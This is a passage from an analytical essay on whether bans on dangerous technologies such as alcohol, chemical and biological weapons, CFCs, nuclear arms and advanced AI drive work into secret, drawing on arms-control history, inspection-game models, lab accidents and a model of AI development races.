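Other estimates make the effect look smaller. Mark Thornton, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the economist Clark Warburton's finding that alcohol purchases fell by perhaps 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30, and added that consumption had been declining since 1910. Figures in American Heritage, from a history by Mark Lender and James Martin, also show a decline beginning before 1920, which they attribute partly to state laws and wartime limits on brewing. Americans of drinking age consumed 2.60 gallons of pure alcohol a year in 1906–10, and only 1.54 gallons in 1936–41, several years after repeal. Comparing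 the years before and after 1920 therefore credits national Prohibition with some changes it did not cause.

*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation Miron offered was that bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations, so illegal alcohol may not have been much more expensive. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that constitutional prohibition had reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%. Since Miron worked on both papers, the differences come from methods and data more than from politics. Most of the evidence points to some reduction in drinking, which was large in the early years and uncertain later.

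A banned trade can go underground and still shrink. Speakeasies and bootleggers show that part of the alcohol trade survived Prohibition, but not how large that part was. People also remember the black market more easily than those who stopped drinking, or drank less, because alcohol was harder to get.

The "iron law of prohibition", a phrase the American drug-law reformer Richard Cowan coined in 1986, holds that stricter enforcement makes the illegal product stronger. A smuggler risks about the same punishment for a barrel of beer as for a barrel of whiskey, but the whiskey contains far more alcohol and sells for far more. Warburton estimated that beer drinking fell by about 70% during Prohibition while consumption of spirits rose slightly. These estimates are good evidence of a shift towards stronger drinks, but they do not show that people drank more alcohol overall.

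There is no obvious reason the iron law should hold for secret research. Bootleggers wanted drinks that were easy to transport, but scientists working in secret want methods that are easy to hide, and these may be slower or less powerful. After the bombing of Osirak, for example, Iraq hid its nuclear work but had to take a harder technical route.

Prohibition is poor evidence for either side in a debate about secret weapons or AI projects, because bootlegging differs too much from large research projects. Anyone can ferment fruit, and a bootlegger earns money from the first bottle. Research is easier to suppress because it may need years of funding and scarce specialists before it produces anything, and it may fail. But a bootlegger has to be known to thousands of customers, any of whom might talk, while a government laboratory has no customers and can have police protection. And if one finished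 weapon is enough for a catastrophe, a 70% fall in research may be much less reassuring than a 70% fall in drinking.

### Why some bans hold

The usual explanations for a successful ban are that the technology had little military value, that substitutes were available, that few people could produce it, that using it was shameful, or that inspectors could check compliance. None of these explains every case.

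Low military value explains the success of the ban on blinding lasers best, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. It also partly explains the success of the ban on chemical weapons. Modern troops have masks and protective suits, wind can blow gas back onto the attacker, and the countries with the largest stockpiles also had nuclear weapons. But Iraq found gas useful against Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, as did the Syrian government against civilians without masks.

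Substitutes mattered most for CFCs. The companies that made CFCs could also make the replacements, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, backed a phase-out. The illegal use of CFC-11 seems to fit this explanation too, since foam makers told campaigners they used it because it was cheaper.

CFCs also had few producers at first, which made them easier to regulate. The violations came later, when small plants could make the gas. But scarcity of producers does not explain the chemical weapons ban, because many chemical companies have the skills to make some kind of poison gas. Even a religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, made sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

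Stigma is harder to measure. Governments accused of using chemical weapons almost always deny it rather than defend it, so they presumably expect an admission to harm them. Fear of disgrace can discourage a government from cheating, but it can also lead a government that does cheat to hide it more carefully, as happened with the Soviet biological programme.

The best evidence for inspections comes from comparing the biological and chemical weapons treaties. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme under a treaty without inspectors, while Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a treaty that had them. The Cold War ended between these two events, so inspections may not explain all of the difference. The protocol on blinding lasers also suggests that inspections are unnecessary when few countries want the weapon. They probably matter most when a few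 treaty members are still tempted to build it.

Sceptics object that states give up only what they do not want, and recent events support them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours that had given up anti-personnel landmines (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided they needed them again. In 2025 all five moved to leave the treaty banning the mines, openly and with the required notice. A government that finds a ban too restrictive can therefore withdraw from it instead of breaking it in secret.

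The objection becomes empty, though, if the only evidence that a state did not want a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, thinks people often make this mistake. When a government declines to build something, they assume it was never practical and that the government would otherwise have raced ahead. Maas has collected examples of technologies that looked promising at the time but that governments delayed or abandoned. He notes that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. He also thinks the historical record understates how common such restraint is.

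Maas's list gives advocates of bans only limited support, because many of the projects ended over cost, technical doubts or bureaucratic infighting. He finds concern about risk, reputation or treaty commitments behind only a few. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them had failed. Maas does not claim that stopping advanced AI would be easy. Governments tended to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing during development, which is not true of AI.

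States sometimes give up weapons they wanted. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both had spent heavily on them, and the Americans had put theirs in Western Europe despite enormous protests. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side inspecting the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. But both countries had kept other nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets. It is much harder to find a case in which rival great powers gave up a weapon that both wanted and neither could replace.

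## Whether secret work is found in time

Two rivals that want the same weapon will both give it up only if each expects to catch the other cheating early enough to respond. People who argue that bans push work underground assume that the rivals would not catch cheating in time. The historical record is mixed. Outsiders spotted South Africa's nuclear test site early, but they missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme for well over a decade.

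A discovery is timely if it comes before breakout and leaves other governments long enough to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency has to quantify this. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's definition of "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, not counting transport or final assembly. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel. An inspection every three months might therefore catch the misuse of spent fuel in time but would be nearly useless for a store of plutonium metal.

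### What it takes to deter a cheat

Suppose a government is considering whether to break a ban. Let P be the chance that others catch it in time, G what it gains if they don't, and L what it loses if they do. A government that weighs nothing else will cheat if

(1 − P) × G > P × L

To deter secret work, the chance of detecting it has to reach G/(G + L), where G is the gain if the work goes undetected and L is the loss if it is caught. That threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

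*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same rule for arms control and a similar one for ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of an inspection, multiplied by the fine, equals the price of the ticket. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, checking one passenger in twenty would be enough. A transport company that finds this too expensive can raise the fine. Treaty members cannot raise L so easily, because it depends on what they are prepared to do to a cheat, and a powerful country may have little to fear from them.

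P in this rule is the would-be cheat's own estimate of the chance of discovery. Soviet leaders expected to keep their biological programme secret, so the actual chance of discovery did not affect their decision.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, the detection probability needed for deterrence is 50% by Avenhaus's formula when there are no false alarms. It rises to 55% if a compliant country has a 20% chance of being falsely accused and a false accusation does it half as much harm as a true one.

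In another of Avenhaus's models, the cheat's gain grows with the time until discovery. If the gain from a year of undetected cheating is three times the loss on discovery, the cheat comes out ahead only if discovery takes more than four months. The model is a fairly good fit for the Chinese factories that made CFC-11, since they earned money from every tonne. A secret bomb project gains nothing until it produces a bomb, so inspectors have more time to find it, but finding it after that may be no use at all.

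### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought his colleagues worried too much about finding violations and too little about what would follow, a concern he put as a question in 1961: "After detection—what?" In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating.

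*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's distinction between "restorative" and punitive responses to cheating. A restorative response returns the military situation to what it would have been without the treaty, usually because the injured country starts building the forbidden weapon too. The cheat is then no worse off than without an agreement, so in the formula L is close to zero and P has to be close to 100%. A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off, but it requires the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that democracies would often do this. They might not want to endanger other policies over a violation that had already happened, and he thought world opinion had a short memory.

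By 2001 there were many more treaties and organisations for dealing with violations. But Roberts points out that when a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments had shown little in Iraq's.

Russia's violation of the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how long a government can continue prohibited work after others detect it. The United States began raising its suspicions with Russia in 2013. The following July, a House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2014), whose title borrowed Iklé's question. Russia kept denying any violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018),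 by 2018 American officials had given Russia the missile's Russian designation, and the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy it. The American withdrawal in 2019, a restorative response in Iklé's sense, allowed the United States to build such missiles again but also allowed Russia to keep the ones it had.

### How the chances add up

Suppose a secret project has five signs that outsiders could detect: purchases of unusual equipment, heavy use of electricity, scientists who stop publishing, large buildings and employees who might talk. If outsiders had a 20% chance of noticing each sign in any given year, and these chances were independent, the probability of the project going unnoticed for a year would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of discovery would therefore be about 67% in one year and 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%, over three years.

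These figures are invented, and they overstate the chance of discovery by treating the five signs as independent. A police state that frightens employees into silence also keeps journalists away from the buildings. An intelligence service that has stopped looking will miss all five signs, which is roughly what happened in the West with Soviet biological weapons after 1972. If there is a 30% chance that a shared cause like these hides everything, the chance of discovery within three years drops to 68%, and it can never exceed 70%, however long the project runs.

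| Hidden project | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent signs | 67% | 96% |
| Two independent signs | 36% | 74% |
| Five signs, 30% chance of a shared failure | 47% | 68% |
| Two signs, 30% chance of a shared failure | 25% | 52% |

If a cheat would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from being caught, deterring it takes a 90% chance of discovery. Only the project with five independent signs and a three-year schedule reaches that level. But if other governments need a year to stop the project, they must discover it in the first two years, and the chance of that is 89%, slightly too low to deter the cheat. A project with the same five signs that takes only six months has a 43% chance of being discovered before it finishes.

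The Manhattan Project produced far more than five signs, so the consultants of 1946 had some reason to think that a programme of that size could not stay hidden. The calculation gives much less reason to expect that small, quick projects in closed countries would be found in time.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

More inspections would raise all these percentages, but even a government that intends to keep its promise often doesn't welcome them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a country is not building a forbidden weapon may also see how to attack that country.

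Their model has two states. B can build up its arms, and A would like to prevent this. Under a deal, A offers B better terms in their other disputes and withdraws the offer if it catches B arming. In each round B can try to arm at a cost k, with a probability λ of succeeding. If B succeeds, A finds out immediately. If B fails, A notices the attempt with probability τ. When A relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible only if

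δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most A can use to reward B. W is what B can expect once it has armed, and V is what B can expect if A punishes it. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes later rounds count a little less. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what B expects to gain.

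A has to watch B more closely if B could arm faster. Suppose S is 10, W − V is 50, k is 1 and there is no discount. If an attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success, A must be able to notice at least a third of failed attempts. If that chance doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, A must be able to notice at least seven out of eight.

A country also has to watch its rival more closely when successful cheating would change the balance of power more. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a country with advanced nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than under a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters much more if nobody is supposed to have any. This counts against complete bans, at least on the finished weapon.

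If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can let inspectors in. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could admit as many inspectors as A wanted. Fear of cheating therefore can't explain by itself why arms control is rare. But openness also improves A's prospects in a war. Suppose A needs an 80% chance of catching B cheating, but any inspections that gave it more than a 60% chance would also reveal so much that A would do better to attack. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

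Coe and Vaynman test the model in three settings, which they say account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

**Iraq after the Gulf War.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was trying to get Saddam overthrown at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. By 2002 American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They based this almost entirely on presumption, because they expected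 such a skilled deceiver to leave no evidence. Groves had reasoned in much the same way about Germany in 1944.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, there would have been no war in 2003. That is probably too strong, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade. Their account of the disputes over inspections is more convincing, because captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime.

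Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties in Washington and London that limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Talks on armies and air forces failed because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so checking a limit would have meant sending inspectors inside. Britain refused to let inspectors in, and it mainly wanted to hide its weakness. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

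In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept the proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. A later American plan limited the most intrusive monitoring to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to conceal waste and incompetence. The two countries signed a treaty banning the missiles in 1987.

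The missile treaty fits the model, but it came while Gorbachev was trying to end the confrontation with the West on almost every front, and better relations could explain much of the change. The other cases are also hard to interpret, because the evidence is largely what officials said they feared, and an official who dislikes a treaty for some other reason can always object that inspectors will steal secrets. Even so, the trade-off appears in countries with very different motives, including some that had nothing forbidden to hide, so a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

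New monitoring technology may make agreements easier or harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that satellites make them easier when they let a country check compliance without asking for access. Better tools for inspectors on the ground can make agreements harder, because the inspected country cannot be sure what else the tools record. Researchers are working on instruments that could confirm that two nuclear warheads are the same without revealing anything about their design, but these help only if both sides can verify how they work.

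### Four kinds of technology

In 2023 two political scientists asked which technologies make this trade-off worse. They rated 24 technologies, meant to cover every kind of weapon or weapon-carrying vehicle that modern states have used to arm themselves, on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

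| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on outside intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Satellites since about 1970: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

**Long-range missiles** became easier to monitor over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and a missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed when Moscow rejected inspections. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become much larger and launched from well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

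Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better American satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate. A 1962 American intelligence estimate gives some support to the other explanation, because it describes a problem that sharper pictures would not have solved. Analysts had already identified the main Soviet space facilities, but the space and military programmes shared rockets and launch sites.

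Battleships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships, so the naval powers could do without shipyard inspections, which might have revealed a good deal about vessels that no treaty covered. For smaller weapons in this group, such as combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, later treaties allowed inspections but restricted their timing and location.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only inspectors inside the plant can tell which it is doing. Governments have accepted such inspections partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. These inspections cover only declared sites, so they missed Iraq's undeclared work.

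Satellites became harder to control by treaty in the 1970s, as they came into wider use and it became harder to tell military ones from civilian ones. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted it was a civilian craft but could not work out how to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could expose secrets about American military and civilian space activities.

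The study also places cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Of these, only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The pattern is clear, but it rests on only 29 cases, two of them in the easiest group. That total counts some technologies more than once because they changed category over time. The researchers also had to decide what counted as high or low, and they do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome. The superpowers might have failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons for political reasons even if the shuttle had never flown.

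### Why oversight has the same problem

If a ban on a technology is hard to verify, regulation of it usually is too. A licensing authority for biotechnology would have to tell vaccine research from weapons research, as inspectors enforcing a ban would, and companies would worry about their trade secrets under either system. Anyone who opposes a ban because it could miss a secret laboratory therefore has to explain how a regulator would find that laboratory.

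Oversight can be harder to enforce than a ban in one respect, because permitted work provides cover for forbidden work. A broader ban removes that cover. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have solved the problem of mechanised armies between the wars by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without inspections, because any lorry would have been a violation, but no government would have given up lorries. The consultants of 1946 relied on the same principle when they proposed to forbid national uranium mines, which few people needed, as well as bombs.

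The two political scientists expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. They suggest that governments restrict how countries use AI instead of what they build, and concede that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Their prediction assumes that inspectors have to tell military AI from civilian AI. A ban on training any system above a certain size would not require this, but it would stop any useful civilian systems that need training on that scale.

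## Whether secret work is more dangerous than open work

Even if a secret project escapes discovery, the underground argument holds only if the project is more dangerous than the same work done openly. In the earlier calculation, the danger multiplier, m, is how many times more dangerous the secret work is. People who make the argument usually treat a high m as obvious.

A project can hide from rivals, inspectors, the public or its own staff. These kinds of secrecy affect safety differently, but they tend to go together. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) point out in *Secret Innovation* that an agency keeping secrets from foreign rivals has to restrict what its own people know, because any of them might be a spy or talk to a journalist. A laboratory hiding from treaty inspectors would have the same reason to withhold information from its own safety experts.

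### Workers who did not know the danger

In 1944 Richard Feynman went from Los Alamos to Oak Ridge to help prevent a nuclear accident that could kill workers at the uranium plant. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* places the problem at Y-12, one of the site's enrichment plants.

Feynman says in *Los Alamos From Below* that his colleagues discovered the danger by luck. The plant kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and see what the staff were doing. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

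The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had worked out that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman recalled that a hundredth of the amount might be enough to start a chain reaction in water. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the reaction would not have destroyed the town.

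Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman with the results. Feynman found that the staff had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall, which Segrè had missed. The simple remedies were to keep the boxes apart and to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. A colonel wanted him to give the staff the rules without the physics. Feynman said that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

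Feynman enjoyed telling stories in which he outwits the Army, so he may have embellished the details over the years. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. No accident happened, so the episode shows how secrecy can create a danger but not how often it does.

The Oak Ridge case is also a poor match for an illegal laboratory. Secrecy at Oak Ridge separated two parts of one enormous lawful project, and the people who could fix the problem were in the other part. In a small illegal laboratory, everyone might know what they were making, but they would have no experts at a place like Los Alamos to call in. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee safety. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin understood chain reactions as well as almost anybody, and both died after accidents at Los Alamos with the same piece of plutonium, in 1945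 and 1946.

Secrecy also keeps out reviewers who might notice flaws in the work. He Jiankui, who hid his embryo editing from the Chinese authorities, wanted to give twin girls a natural mutation that protects against HIV. Scientists who later read his unpublished manuscript found that he had not reproduced the mutation in either girl. A proper review would very likely have stopped him. However, a few foreign scientists knew of his plans in advance. Some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly.

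### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted south. At least 66 people died. Nobody warned the city's doctors, who did not identify the disease until an autopsy about eight days later. Antibiotics can cure anthrax if treatment starts early, and many victims fell ill a week or more after the leak, so a prompt warning would probably have saved some of them.

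Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the outbreak, found it plausible at the time. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the military was to blame.

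Meselson took a team to the city that year to investigate. The researchers interviewed the victims' families, visited the cemetery and obtained an official list of the dead. They mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the weapons laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on 2 April. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have made people ill in a straight line downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had also kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

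Sverdlovsk is good evidence that secrecy makes an accident worse, but it is harder to say whether secrecy made the leak more likely. Alibek, the Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next had started work without it. He was not there, and the same mistake could happen in an open laboratory.

Accidents happen in open laboratories too. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England. The World Health Organization had already criticised the laboratory's facilities. Doctors took nearly two weeks to recognise the disease, but health officials then traced and isolated her contacts. An official inquiry examined the laboratory's failings, and other laboratories became keener to give up their smallpox stocks. Because the Sverdlovsk accident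 was kept secret, Soviet biologists had no such chance to learn from it.

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons at Sverdlovsk since the 1940s, so the later ban on them did not cause the secrecy there. But the ban gave Soviet officials another reason to lie in 1979, because telling the truth would have meant admitting they had violated the treaty.

### Managers who prefer not to know

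Managers who might be expected to keep a secret programme safe may choose not to check on it. Joseph and Poznansky use a mathematical model to explain why.

In the model, a researcher has an idea whose testing would be controversial. Whoever orders the test bears its full political and moral cost, and whoever approves the finished device bears the full cost of that decision. A colleague who did not make the decision bears only a fraction of the cost. Some invented numbers show what follows:

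- The test has a 30% chance of promising results.
- A promising device is worth 100 to both people.
- Approving the device costs 50, and ordering the test costs 20.
- The one who did not decide bears a fifth of either cost.

If the researcher asks permission, the manager expects to gain 0.3 × (100 − 50) = 15 from the test. That is less than its cost of 20, so he refuses. If she runs it in secret, she expects to gain 0.3 × (100 − 10) = 27, because he will bear most of the cost of approving the device. So she goes ahead, even though the two of them want exactly the same things.

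The manager may well guess what she is doing. If he investigates, he will have to stop the test and gain nothing. If he looks away, he still expects 15 from the results and bears only 4 of the cost, so he gains 11. He will not monitor her even if monitoring is free and reveals everything. With these numbers, he would keep looking away until the expected cost of the test reached 75, five times the most he would have approved openly. In practice, the researcher's scruples set the limit, so the manager has a reason to pick someone with few of them. Joseph and Poznansky call the ideal recruit an "unscrupulous patriot", someone untroubled by the research but anxious not to give the country a device that fails.

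They illustrate this with MKULTRA, a CIA programme of experiments in mind control. In April 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and exempted his $300,000 budget from financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it, including men whom sex workers had lured to a CIA apartment in San Francisco. Frank Olson, an Army employee, fell to his death from a hotel window nine days after the agency secretly drugged him. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter but did not formally reprimand him, and the investigators did not examine the rest of the programme. Parts of MKULTRA continued for years, until Gottlieb himself concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful.

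The case fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Dulles knew roughly what was going on and did not much mind. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his superiors, and he later destroyed files on the orders of Richard Helms, then the CIA director. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, has nevertheless published more than 1,200 records on the CIA's mind-control research.

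The same arrangement sometimes produces something valuable. In the mid-1950s, Air Force officers wanted to build a satellite to photograph the Soviet Union. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, refused to support serious development and forbade them even to build a mock-up without his approval. The officers then proposed to announce that the project was over and continue it secretly through the CIA, whose director could spend money without receipts. The result was CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite.

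Joseph and Poznansky expect secret organisations to abandon more of their ideas after testing than open ones do, but also to have more spectacular successes, because they try ideas that open ones would reject at the start. CORONA is weaker support for this than it appears. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved the CIA project, and American officials suddenly took satellites much more seriously, so the Air Force might have got its money openly. Even so, the model is a reason not to assume that a covert programme will be slow and incompetent, especially if a rich government is paying.

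### How secrecy slows the work

For most projects, though, secrecy is a handicap. At Los Alamos, a group of talented young men from the Army ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group and got permission to explain the purpose, it solved nine problems in three months, nine times the previous rate. Some of the improvement must have had other causes, since Feynman's predecessor had become too absorbed in playing with the machines to supervise anyone, and the group also learned to run several problems at once.

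Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. The physicist Robert Wilson told Feynman about secret uranium research at Princeton before Feynman had agreed to join. Feynman refused but promised to keep quiet, then soon changed his mind because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. Under a ban, recruiters would have to admit a crime to each candidate they approached, and anyone who refused could report them. Scientists who joined would have to stop publishing, which would damage their careers outside the project. Buying equipment in small lots through middlemen to avoid attention also takes time.

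A project that does less work lowers r, the share of the activity that continues. Its small size can also lower m, since an accident with less material will usually harm fewer people.

Open work may sometimes be more dangerous than secret work, because other people can copy it. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, which identified the methods of making bomb material that had worked, and the Soviet government soon printed a Russian translation. In 2001 Australian researchers who had been trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that somebody would try the same with a human virus.

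Inspectors can see work that the public cannot, however. A regulator could require a laboratory to report dangerous results to officials and keep them out of journals. This would give up some benefits of publication, including criticism from scientists elsewhere, but someone outside the laboratory would still check the work.

### Races between rivals who can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, concluded that a race to build a powerful AI is more dangerous the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. This is nearly the opposite of a common worry about secret work, that rivals who cannot see each other's progress will assume the worst and hurry, which is how the atomic bomb project began.

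In their model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

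If two teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if the lead is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the team behind could profitably overtake it by taking more risk. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing, not even their own capability, both choose s = μ/(2e), up to the maximum of 1. Working the model through for two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

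| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row. Information about a rival makes no difference in the first row, adds to the danger in the second, and reduces it in the third, where the enmity is milder and capability matters less. Much of the danger comes from teams learning about themselves, which a rule about secrecy could hardly prevent.

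The result depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, each team chooses its level of safety once, and nobody can negotiate, inspect a rival or share a safety technique. The model also assumes that teams judge the odds correctly, even when they lack information. It therefore leaves out mistakes like Compton's in 1942, when he misjudged how close Germany was to a bomb. The main reason to expect openness to calm a race is that it could correct such mistakes.

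CORONA provided a partial test. John F. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind in missiles. By September 1961, with the help of CORONA's satellite photographs, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. Learning that they were ahead may have made American leaders less nervous, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

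### Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

Secrecy would matter less if countries could share safety knowledge without sharing their other secrets. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks at whether the United States helped other countries prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. One method is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union know about the idea, partly through a public speech. In the 1990s the United States worked with Russia on warhead safety but declined to share the locks with China, and it later limited what it gave Pakistan.

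Ding argues that countries can share simple safety methods as general ideas, while complex ones need close contact between scientists. The early locks were simple enough for a general description to be useful. Later ones were built into the weapon, so explaining them risked revealing how the weapon worked, and a rival's engineers would have needed practical help from people they trusted. American and Russian weapons scientists had built that kind of relationship by the mid-1990s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn.

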